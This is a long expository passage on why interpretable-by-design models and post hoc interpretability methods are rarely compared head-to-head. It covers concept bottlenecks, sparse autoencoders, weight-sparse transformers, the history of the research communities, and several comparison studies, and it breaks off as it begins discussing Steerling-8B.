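# Why interpretable-by-design models and post hoc interpretability are rarely tested against each other

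## Two approaches to interpretability and what counts as a test between them

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how a trained model arrives at its outputs. A neural network computes its outputs from millions or billions of numerical weights, which are set by a training procedure rather than by engineers. So a network can score well on every available test and still rely on a cue that will fail later. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) recounts a case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, in which a model for predicting the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their risk low.

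Researchers have two broad ways of catching such faults. Some build interpretable-by-design models, constraining the architecture or training so that people can read parts of the computation. Others practise post hoc interpretability, analysing a finished model whose training was not changed to make the analysis easier. They usually study dense models, which here means ordinary neural networks trained with no interpretability constraint.

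### One fault, two repairs

Suppose a recruiter's software sorts short biographies into professors and nurses, and nearly all the professors in its training data are men and nearly all the nurses women. The classifier learns to rely on names and pronouns because they predict the label, and later it misclassifies male nurses. Researchers use almost exactly this fault as a test case. Their data come from Bias in Bios, which De-Arteaga and colleagues released in 2019. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives its size as about 400,000 biographies, each labeled with one of 28 professions and a binary gender. In the most extreme version, in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), gender predicts profession perfectly in the training data. Accuracy on similar data then can't reveal the fault, but accuracy on a balanced test set, with as many men as women in each profession, can.

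A by-design team might build a concept bottleneck, a layer that routes the prediction through variables labelled with human concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this for knee x-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs, and for bird photographs, with concepts such as wing colour. For the biographies the concepts might be "teaches courses", "publishes research" and "treats patients". Annotators mark which concepts $c$ hold for each training text $x$. The team then trains one function $g$ to predict the concepts and another, $f$, to predict the profession $y$ from the predicted concepts alone:

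$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

The output depends on the input only through $\hat c$. If $f$ is linear, the audit starts with its weights. If the concept list had included "uses feminine pronouns", a large weight from that concept to "nurse" would be easy to see, and the team could delete the concept and refit $f$. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) is named for this kind of repair. A user can also correct a single case by overwriting one concept and rerunning $f$. When Koh and colleagues simulated this on the x-rays, replacing two predicted concepts with the radiologists' values reduced the typical error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

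The harder case is when another concept encodes gender. If most women in the training data are nurses, $g$ can learn to raise "treats patients" whenever the text contains "she". The weights of $f$ then don't reveal that the model uses gender. This is usually called concept leakage, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the by-design model Steerling-8B, gives nearly the same example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Checking how accurately $g$ predicts the concepts may not help, since a validation set with the same skew can hide the problem, as Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote. An auditor would need a more active test, such as swapping the pronouns in a biography and checking whether $\hat c$ changes. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) accordingly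 treats the bottleneck as able to reduce reliance on shortcuts, but not guaranteed to.

A post hoc analyst starts with an existing dense classifier. As the network processes a biography, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. The simplest tool is a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that the analyst trains on those activations to predict gender. If the probe succeeds, information about gender is present at that layer. But the network's prediction of profession may not depend on that information, which Madsen and colleagues consider the main weakness of probes.

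To find something to change, the analyst can train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a few active features out of many:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d\, a + b_d.$$

Training pushes $\hat h$ towards $h$ while penalising the number or size of active entries in $a$. The analyst reads the texts that activate a given feature most strongly and guesses what it stands for. Marks and colleagues, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), turned this into a repair procedure called SHIFT and ran it on the biographies:

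1. Find the classifier's circuit, the subset of its parts (here, autoencoder features) that is enough to reproduce the behaviour.
2. Have a person inspect each feature in the circuit and judge whether it bears on profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero, optionally retrain the last layer, and measure accuracy on balanced data.

The researchers judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. For comparison, they also removed the 55 features that contributed most to *gender* accuracy on the balanced set, which can be identified only with the balanced labels. Removing the features they had judged irrelevant worked as well, without any retraining.

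Later versions of the test often don't use a person to choose the features. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranks the features with a probe trained on gender labels and sets the top ones to zero. This takes less work, but whoever supplies the labels already knows that the fault involves gender, so the test covers repairing the fault but not finding it.

### Where the line runs, and Rudin's objection

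Lipton separated transparency ("how does the model work?") from post hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"). He saw an advantage in post hoc explanation because it lets people interpret an opaque model without giving up predictive performance. He also warned that the division is not absolute, and he doubted that any model family is automatically interpretable, since a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The division is somewhat clearer when it is based on how the model was trained. A weight-sparse transformer, a language model trained with most of its weights held at zero, then counts as interpretable by design, even though people still have to search for its circuits after training.

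*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against post hoc interpretability. Rudin calls a model interpretable if it is "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects known structure in its domain. She uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that imitates a black box. She argues that if the imitation matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box, so any explanation kept alongside the original must be wrong somewhere, and its users cannot tell where.

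A post hoc explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still misrepresent how the model produces them. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to its outputs and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so an imitation can use race to reproduce the outputs of a model that doesn't use it. Rudin adds that the explanation makes debugging harder because there are now two models to troubleshoot.

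Rudin's criticism applies only partly to the tools in the biography example. Rudin was criticizing explanations that imitate a model's outputs. An analyst who zeroes a feature inside the dense model and measures the result is experimenting on the model itself, so the COMPAS objection is much weaker there. The worry about fidelity partly remains, because a sparse autoencoder is also a separate model. Its reconstruction $\hat h$ never quite equals $h$, and the analyst can't inspect whatever is lost in the difference. Madsen and colleagues go further, arguing that a feature may reconstruct an activation without being a causal unit in the computation. They are promoting their own product, but the gap they describe is real. Testing whether it matters for repair requires attempting repairs.

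### Readability, faithfulness and repair

When the two sides argue, they often shift between three questions: whether people can read the model, whether an explanation is faithful to it, and whether either one helps somebody find or repair a fault. The answers can differ for the same system. "Predicted to reoffend because of race" is a readable account of COMPAS that may be false, while a printout of every weight in a network is perfectly faithful but impossible to read. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls understandability orthogonal to faithfulness for this reason.

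*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes a weak sense of faithfulness from a strong one. Behavioural faithfulness requires the explanation to give the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness also requires its steps to match the model's internal steps. Madsen and colleagues make part of this idea measurable. They use the explanation to predict the change $\hat\Delta\ell$ that an intervention will cause in the model's score for an output, then carry out the intervention and measure the actual change $\Delta\ell$. The explanation passes if $|\Delta\ell - \hat\Delta\ell| \le \xi$, where $\xi$ is a tolerance fixed beforehand.

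By-design researchers often regard this part as settled. *Position* (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, nine of whom used only interpretable models and no post hoc methods. When asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct, some replied that the model was inherently interpretable. That is a reasonable answer about faithfulness, leakage aside, but it doesn't address repair.

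Koh and colleagues built concept bottleneck models for x-rays, using either a small nonlinear network or a single linear layer as $f$, the function that predicts the outcome from the concepts. The two versions had similar task and concept accuracy before any concepts were corrected. The linear layer is easier to read, but correcting its concepts improved its predictions less, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

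A classifier can also be repaired without interpreting it, by training on balanced biographies if they are available. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) includes a classifier trained this way as an upper bound. Orgad and colleagues criticize interpretability researchers for grading "on a curve" by comparing their methods only with one another, when they should also try to outperform standard remedies such as prompting and fine-tuning. This criticism applies to both interpretable-by-design and post hoc methods.

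The two approaches are rarely compared on how well they help researchers repair a model, including finding what to repair. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a debugging claim is falsifiable only if it has a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for success. The biography task meets at least the last requirement. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* reports profession accuracy, gender leakage (where 50 percent, or chance level, is best) and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. Calculating these scores doesn't require features or concepts, so researchers can use them to compare a bottleneck model with a repaired dense model.

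### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by how close they come to actual use.

- Application-grounded evaluation puts people on a real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, say, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task. A participant might see an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output, or name the change that would alter it.
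- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. A formal quantity such as sparsity stands in for the quality of the explanation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim think most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that class of model.

They saw early on that proxy metrics may not be comparable across methods, and asked how to compare a model sparse in features with one sparse in prototypes. A real task avoids this problem because every method is judged by the same outcome. For human-grounded tests, they wanted a measure that doesn't depend on whether the explanation is the model itself or a post hoc reading of a black box. They also proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and success on the task in each cell. A concept bottleneck and a sparse autoencoder could each have a column. They expected the table to be expensive. *Post-hoc Interpretability for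 Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of language processing, found that researchers in that field rarely did application-grounded evaluation, which is slow and specific to each application.

SHIFT on the biographies falls somewhere between the levels. A person did look for the fault, but the fault was artificial and the researchers acted as the analysts. The automated versions involve no human analyst, so they can't show whether a person would have found the fault. They still measure a change in what the classifier does, which is more informative than a sparsity count.

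### What a head-to-head comparison holds equal

A head-to-head comparison is a study in which both approaches attempt the same practical task, with the same fault, data and scoring, on comparable models with comparable budgets. If the study is about discovery, neither team can know the fault in advance.

A test between the two approaches also has to apply both of them. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species appeared with its own kind of scenery in training. They then shuffled the pairings for the test. The standard dense model got 62.7 percent of test images wrong, and the bottleneck models got between 48 and 50 percent wrong. This is good evidence that a well-chosen bottleneck can resist a misleading cue, though the researchers did not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to do the same. But nobody used post hoc methods to analyse or repair the standard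 model, so the experiment did not test the two approaches against each other.

Comparable capability matters because an interpretability constraint can reduce accuracy. On the ordinary bird photographs, the standard model erred 17.5 percent of the time and the bottleneck models between 19.9 and 24.3 percent, so a bottleneck model could do better on repair and still be the worse classifier. A constraint does not always reduce accuracy, though. Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS.

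Effort is harder to equalise because the two sides spend it at different times. The bottleneck team has concepts labelled before anyone knows what will go wrong, while the post hoc team trains an autoencoder and spends hours reading its output afterwards. The number of faults in the audit may also affect which side has the advantage, so that one approach does better with one fault and the other with fifty. A fair study therefore has to fix the number of faults and count annotation, computing and staff time in the same budget.

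A test should also account for the analysts' skill. If the inventors of SHIFT inspect the features while newcomers read the bottleneck, the result may only reflect the difference in experience. A study could give analysts equal training and assign them to methods at random, which better isolates the effect of the method. It could instead have specialists use their own method, which comes closer to showing the best each method can do.

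Comparing a new method with its own predecessor meets few of these demands. *HiBug2* (2025) presents a tool for finding groups of images on which a classifier errs. All four participants in its user study preferred the tool to the earlier HiBug on every criterion. Among interpretable-by-design models, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports higher accuracy than every other bottleneck variant it tested. Such results help someone who has already chosen an approach but are of little use to someone still choosing, because the old and new versions usually share the same weaknesses. For example, if gender leaks into the concept "treats patients" in both bottleneck models, the new one can score higher and still misclassify male nurses.

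## How the research communities came to work apart

A fair comparison of the two approaches requires both a good interpretable-by-design model and a good analysis of a dense one. The people who do these two kinds of work often belong to groups that publish in different places and learned the subject in different ways. The best-documented split is between mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network through its internal parts and their causal roles, and an older group of researchers who were already studying language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, tell the history of this split. Both come from the older group and rely partly on social media posts, so this is a participants' account, but most of the dates and papers in it are easy to check.

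### From saliency maps to circuits

In 2020, many machine learning researchers still treated image classification as the centre of their field. Saphra examined that year's papers at ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Over three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference, where much language research appears.

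For image classifiers, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. Researchers typically estimate each pixel's effect from the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. By 2020 these maps had a growing number of critics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, mentions two of their complaints, that some methods barely respond to changes in the model's parameters and that some produce a different map after a change to the input that has no effect on the model.

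Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set his own work apart from saliency maps. The term first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of posts that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. The researchers wanted to explain what neurons do in terms of the weights that connect them. They found neurons that respond to curves and traced how later neurons combine these curves into more complicated shapes. A saliency map can show that a curved region of an image affected the network's output, but not what the network did with it.

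Circuits and saliency maps are both post hoc, since both start from a trained classifier. So when Olah chose the word "mechanistic", he was distinguishing one kind of post hoc analysis from another, and the distinction did not involve interpretable-by-design models.

### Two groups studying language models

Some of the Circuits researchers moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they switched from vision to language. In 2022 they described induction heads, components that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to whatever followed it. This style of analysis had been new in computer vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language processing it continued work others had been doing since about 2016. Those researchers had trained probes, studied attention patterns and traced behaviours to individual neurons, and many had checked their findings with causal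 interventions. They had run a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and ACL had given interpretability its own track at the main conference in 2020.

The newcomers mostly came from outside language processing, and some came from outside machine learning. Many joined because they thought language models might pose an existential risk and that understanding the models could reduce it. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many established researchers didn't know that a second community was forming. The newcomers may have taken the established researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

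The routes into the field differed too. Since 2021 many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability have entered through MATS, a programme that trains people in alignment research. Charities associated with effective altruism have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic work. The mechanistic community preferred general machine learning conferences and its own workshops to ACL and BlackboxNLP, so a mechanistic paper and an older-style paper on the same language model would often go to different reviewers.

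When mechanistic researchers began publishing at academic conferences, the older group objected that they were ignoring earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that one paper had overlooked about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Others said the newcomers were reinventing probing.

By 2022, it was hard to say what the label "mechanistic" covered. In a guide to the field that year, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, classed activation patching as mechanistic. This technique replaces some of a model's activations with activations from another run and measures how the output changes. Nanda credited it to the paper on ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, but classed ROME itself as non-mechanistic, although it uses activation patching. Two other teams had already applied the technique to neural networks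 in 2020, two years before ROME.

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current meanings of "mechanistic". In the strictest sense, it covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network. More loosely, it covers any study of a model's internals. Some people use it for whatever the mechanistic community produces, and others for interpretability research in general. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to the two communities by how the lead authors entered the field. None of the four meanings depends on whether the model was constrained during training.

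By 2024 the two communities showed signs of reconciling. Established NLP researchers often spoke at mechanistic workshops, and BlackboxNLP had invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023. Many established NLP researchers had also started to call their own work mechanistic, which Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute partly to the funding and students the word attracts. But mechanistic researchers still rarely submitted to the specialised NLP tracks, as Nanda conceded at the BlackboxNLP panel.

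### Two communities, each with both approaches

This quarrel was almost entirely between people doing post hoc work, whether with probes, attention maps, circuits or sparse autoencoders. The long-running argument over interpretable-by-design models took place mostly in explainable AI (XAI), an older research community than the mechanistic one. XAI researchers explain model predictions, often for the people who use them. Rudin wrote of a "chasm" between explaining black boxes and using inherently interpretable models in 2018, two years before Olah's term appeared.

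It follows that the divide between XAI and mechanistic interpretability is a different divide from the one between by-design and post hoc work. Each community contains both approaches:

| | Post hoc interpretability | Interpretable by design |
|---|---|---|
| **XAI** | SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the input features | Concept bottlenecks; prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing its parts with learned examples |
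| **Mechanistic interpretability** | Sparse autoencoders; circuit discovery in dense models | SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons easier to read; weight-sparse transformers |

How easily two teams can compare their methods depends on where they appear in this table. Within XAI, comparison is fairly easy. Someone with loan records can fit a short list of rules, or fit a black box and explain it with SHAP. Both approaches use the same data and measure of accuracy, and XAI reviewers would be qualified to judge either paper.

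In mechanistic interpretability, some of the same people have worked on both approaches. Nelson Elhage was the first author of Anthropic's 2021 report on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, which contains the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability. He was also the first author of the 2022 report on SoLU, or softmax linear units. Ordinary neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. SoLU tries to prevent this during training by making the neurons in a layer compete. If $u$ is the list of inputs to the neurons, their outputs are

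$$\sigma(u) = u \odot \mathrm{softmax}(u),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The softmax turns the inputs into positive shares that add up to one, and larger inputs get disproportionately large shares. With two neurons and $u = (4, 1)$, the shares are about 0.95 and 0.05, so the outputs are about 3.8 and 0.05. The stronger neuron keeps nearly all of its signal and the weaker one almost disappears.

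This made more neurons respond to a single recognisable concept. But the network also packed many features into the suppressed activations, which a later rescaling step could amplify again, so part of the computation remained as hard to interpret as before. Barez and colleagues see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, as in weight-sparse transformers, instead of one layer at a time.

Mechanistic researchers can also use post hoc tools on by-design models. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a trained language model so that each of its attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, drew on only a few words or word fragments. They then applied an existing method for tracing circuits and found that fewer components stood between one feature and the next. Teams like this share models, text and analysis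 methods with researchers who study dense transformers, and can expect many of the same reviewers, so their work is a natural place for direct comparisons to appear.

Post hoc researchers in the two communities have some common ground as well, because SHAP and a sparse autoencoder can be applied to the same dense model. Gradients, the basis of many saliency maps, have even returned as a mechanistic tool. Edge attribution patching, for example, estimates how much one internal connection contributes to an answer. The analyst runs the model on a clean input and on a corrupted one, records the signal $h$ that the connection carries each time, and computes

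$$s \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\,\bigl(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupt}}\bigr),$$

where $M$ is a score such as the model's preference for the correct answer. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the connections together, whereas an earlier method, ACDC, needs a separate run for each connection that it tests. The gradient is of the same kind that a saliency map uses, taken at an internal connection instead of a pixel.

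By-design researchers in XAI and in mechanistic interpretability share an aim but constrain different things. A concept bottleneck constrains what a model's variables mean, while a weight-sparse transformer constrains only how its parts connect, so researchers still have to discover what the parts mean. Because of this difference, Barez and colleagues reserve "interpretable-by-design" for structural constraints such as sparsity and put concept bottlenecks in a separate category. They also state that a bottleneck can't discover features, because its concepts are fixed beforehand. That seems too strong, since they cite newer bottleneck models that extract concepts automatically.

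The weakest links are between diagonally opposite cells of the table, such as those containing concept bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders. Koh and colleagues trained their bottleneck models on labelled images, while sparse autoencoders are usually applied to language models and unlabelled text. The two kinds of work most likely have different reviewers too. Yet testing XAI's best-known by-design model against a leading mechanistic tool would mean comparing concept bottlenecks with sparse autoencoders. Steerling-8B, a language model built around labelled concepts, is a partial exception because its developers treat sparse autoencoders as a competitor.

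SHAP needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so a researcher could apply it to a weight-sparse transformer. But it would not use the sparse connections, which are the reason for training such a model.

### What citation counts can show

If the communities work apart, papers on concept bottlenecks should rarely cite papers on sparse autoencoders, and vice versa. The published citation studies don't test this because they divide the literature in other ways.

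In *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, Jacovi (2023) collected 5,199 XAI papers published through the end of 2022 and studied citations between academic fields. He found that XAI papers in computer science cite those in psychology more often than the reverse, whereas XAI papers in medicine cite those in computer science more often than the reverse. He did not separate by-design papers from post hoc ones, or XAI from mechanistic interpretability. His collection probably also misses much mechanistic work, because his keyword search required at least two matches from a list that included "interpretability" and "saliency" but not "mechanistic" or "circuit". He added papers from curated lists and citation links, but these were unlikely to include findings shared only on forums.

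Still, one of his lists gives the ten computer science papers that XAI papers in computer science cite most. Eight present post hoc methods, with SHAP and a similar method, LIME, at the top. The other two are Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper on evaluation and a review of what the social sciences know about explanation, so none presents an interpretable-by-design model. Post hoc methods seem to have had most of the attention within that part of XAI, but we can't tell from the list whether by-design researchers cite them as rivals or as background.

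*Explaining Explanations* (2018) describes an analysis, from before the mechanistic label existed, of 289 core papers and the 12,412 papers that cite them. The analysis found nine research communities, including "interpretable ML and classifier explainers". If that name describes the papers well, by-design and post hoc researchers in XAI were close enough in the citation network to count as one group. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) also uses citation statistics, but to judge how much interpretability research has influenced language processing as a whole.

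Publication counts are even less informative. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) found 1,963 publications from 2024 for "explainable artificial intelligence" in the Web of Science database, against 23 for "mechanistic interpretability". They warn that the second figure is too low, because many authors don't use the term and much of the work appeared on blogs and forums. The counts also depend heavily on the wording of the search. For the same year, "interpretable artificial intelligence" returned 64 publications, while "interpretable machine learning" returned 960.

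None of these studies counts citations between by-design and post hoc papers, or between XAI and mechanistic interpretability. The evidence that the communities work apart is therefore the history that Saphra and Wiegreffe tell, complaints from people involved, and what reviewers of each literature choose to include. This is reasonable evidence of separation between the two groups studying language models, but weaker evidence of separation between XAI and mechanistic interpretability. It also doesn't show how many comparisons the separation has prevented.

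### When one organiser had both approaches

Separate communities can't be the whole explanation, because organisers have sometimes had access to both approaches. In 2018 FICO, a credit-scoring company, ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with Google and several universities. Entrants received anonymised credit records for thousands of people with home equity credit lines and had to predict who would default.

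Accounts differ on what else they had to do. A Duke University team that included Rudin understood the task as building a black box and then explaining it. When FICO announced the winners, it wrote that it had asked for models with both high accuracy and explainability. BigDATAwire (2018), a trade news site, had described the goal similarly that May. Under that wording, an interpretable-by-design model was a valid entry.

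The Duke team tried deep networks, classical linear models and several interpretable models, and found that their accuracy differed by less than 1 percent, which it regarded as within the margin of sampling error. So it submitted an interpretable model rather than a black box. The model was made of smaller models that a bank customer could follow one at a time, and it came with an interactive tool for exploring the predictions.

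The competition's judges never got to use that tool, because the organisers decided after the deadline not to give them any interactive visualisations. According to FICO, the winning entry scored highest in an evaluation of how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the domain but couldn't see the model's prediction. The evaluation also considered how long the explanations took to go through. The Duke entry did not win, but FICO did its own separate evaluation, and the team received a recognition award for the work, which it later described in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021).

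This was close to a direct contest. The entrants had the same data and the same outcome to predict, and at least one team took the by-design route. But the score measured how well and how quickly somebody could use an explanation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim would call human-grounded evaluation. Nobody had to find or repair a fault in a model. The organisers could, for example, have corrupted some of the credit records and checked which entries helped a data scientist notice. Without such a task, we can learn little about debugging from the result, and the decision on visualisations makes even the ranking of explanations hard to interpret.

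DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, funded both approaches in its XAI programme, which ran from about 2017 to 2021. Some teams changed how deep networks learn, or used more structured models, so that people could follow them. Others explained a black box from its behaviour. The programme emphasised experiments with users, which typically compared people who saw a system's explanations with people who used the system without them. Such a comparison can show that an explanation helps, but not whether the same people would have done better with another team's model, built on the other approach. The programme therefore didn't make the two approaches compete.

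### The divide in 2026

The split that Saphra and Wiegreffe described has since narrowed. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, report that scattered communities have increasingly converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability". The looser meaning of the term has also spread. Posters at the 2026 ICML mechanistic interpretability workshop included work with linear probes, which the older language group was using before Olah coined the term.

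But this convergence mostly brings together people who do post hoc work. Barez and colleagues give by-design methods a section of their survey, covering SoLU, weight-sparse training, sparse attention and two designs that change the network's basic operations. But none of the six research orientations they then identify in the field is building interpretable models. In the "pragmatic" orientation, researchers work on tasks that are useful for safety, and in the "ambitious" one they seek a complete understanding of a model's computation. In two others they study training, one to explain how mechanisms develop and one to predict and control what models learn. The second of these allows for changes to objectives and architectures, but its main purpose is to stop bad behaviour from developing. In the last two, researchers have models explain themselves or automate the analysis. Barez and colleagues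 present by-design work as a blend of the pragmatic and ambitious orientations, and suggest that it may for now be a separate "Engineering" orientation.

Concept bottleneck models are less central to mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that these models "could be considered mechanistic", but list them among the topics they discuss without covering in depth. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, approaching the subject from XAI, classify mechanistic interpretability as post hoc, which leaves no obvious place for SoLU and weight-sparse transformers.

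*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review published in July, sets the most restrictive boundaries. Its inclusion criteria favour transformers, and the eligible methods include circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, which change a model's output by shifting its activations. The criteria exclude classical machine learning models, unrelated neural architectures and black-box perturbations. That rules out Rudin's three-rule model and SHAP, and probably Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks for x-rays. These limits are sensible for a review of one field, but someone who learned the subject from it would know several ways to analyse a transformer and very little about the models that XAI researchers would offer as an alternative.

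## The comparisons that exist and what they measured

Six recent studies of language models come close to a head-to-head comparison. Each compares a model that has some built-in readable structure with an alternative, and in four of them the builders of the readable model also chose the alternative. Only two studies equipped the alternative with tools that a post hoc researcher would be likely to choose for changing a model's behaviour.

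### Dense models read neuron by neuron

The best-known comparison comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while holding most of their weights at zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections is less able to share a concept with many other neurons.

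The opponents were dense models with a comparable pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which a model has to choose between two continuations. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task and model they searched for the smallest sufficient circuit by pruning:

1. They put a switch on every node. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that the layers pass along.
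2. Switching a node off froze its value at its average over the training text.
3. They trained the switches to keep the error on the task low while leaving as few nodes on as possible, until the circuit reached a fixed target loss.
4. They counted the edges, meaning the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

If $x_i$ is the value of node $i$ and $\bar x_i$ is its average, the switch does this:

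$$x_i \;\to\; H(\tau_i)\,x_i + \bigl(1 - H(\tau_i)\bigr)\,\bar x_i,$$

where $H(\tau_i)$ is 1 if the trained number $\tau_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A step like this gives gradient training nothing to follow, so the researchers used the slope of a smooth curve in its place.

The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense models at the same task loss. The sparse-model circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges. Switching off only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

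Using the same pruning on both models makes the counts comparable, but it puts the dense model at a disadvantage. Dense networks appear to represent many more features than they have neurons (superposition), so one concept is spread over many neurons. Post hoc researchers train sparse autoencoders largely to avoid working with raw neurons. The factor of 16 therefore shows that sparse training makes neurons better units of explanation, but not how hard the dense model would be to understand with the best tools for dense models. Gao and colleagues mention earlier circuits made of autoencoder features, which needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges, but those came from other models and tasks.

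Leo Gao was also first author on a 2024 paper about scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders. The team therefore knew the rival method well, so a divide between research communities can't explain this omission.

The study's most practical result came from one of three circuits that the researchers interpreted by hand, which took about a day each. To judge how deeply a list is nested, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to leave the outer bracket unclosed. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar capability. Reading the sparse model therefore led the researchers to a real fault, but nobody looked for that fault in the dense models with post hoc tools, or simply tried long lists to see what happened, so we don't know whether the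 sparse model made it any easier to find.

### Single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short rule could describe when an individual weight matters. They sampled nonzero weights from Gao and colleagues' code model, from a pair of models, one sparse and one dense, that Drori had trained on simple stories, and from Pythia-70m, a small public dense model.

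Their program sets a weight to zero and finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. Another language model reads those places and writes about 100 candidate rules as small computer functions. For one weight in the story model, the affected places clustered around verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted". The program then tests each rule $f$ by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applies:

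$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{CE_\varnothing - CE_0}.$$

Here $CE_0$ is the intact model's prediction error, $CE_\varnothing$ is the error with the weight removed everywhere, and $CE_f$ is the error with the weight kept only where the rule applies. A second quantity, the inverse, is computed by keeping the weight only where the rule does *not* apply. The rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. The rule passes if its score is at least 0.75 and it applies to no more than half of the text.

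Suppose removing a weight adds 10 units of error. If keeping it only where the rule applies leaves 2 of those units, the recovery is 0.8. If keeping it everywhere else leaves 9, the inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.8, and the rule passes.

The researchers applied this test in three increasingly strict stages. They scored each rule first on the text that had inspired it, then on new text, and finally on ten more samples of new text, where its average score had to reliably exceed the threshold.

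| Model | Same text | New text | Ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture and were both trained on stories. The sparse model has 1.6 times as many interpretable weights as the dense one on the easiest test, and more than six times as many on the strictest. Most of the difference appears only when the evaluation uses new text.

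The comparison again left out the tools usually used to interpret dense models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim themselves regard the individual weights of a dense model as the wrong units to interpret, because of superposition. They point to methods that decompose a trained model's weights into learned components, which would have been more suitable for the comparison. The rules are also of limited use for repair, because they describe only when a weight matters. Correcting a fault also requires knowing what the weight contributes and how changing it would affect the rest of the model.

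### What Steerling-8B's concept module costs

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs made a different kind of comparison, to find out how much capability a language model loses when its developers build in readable concepts.

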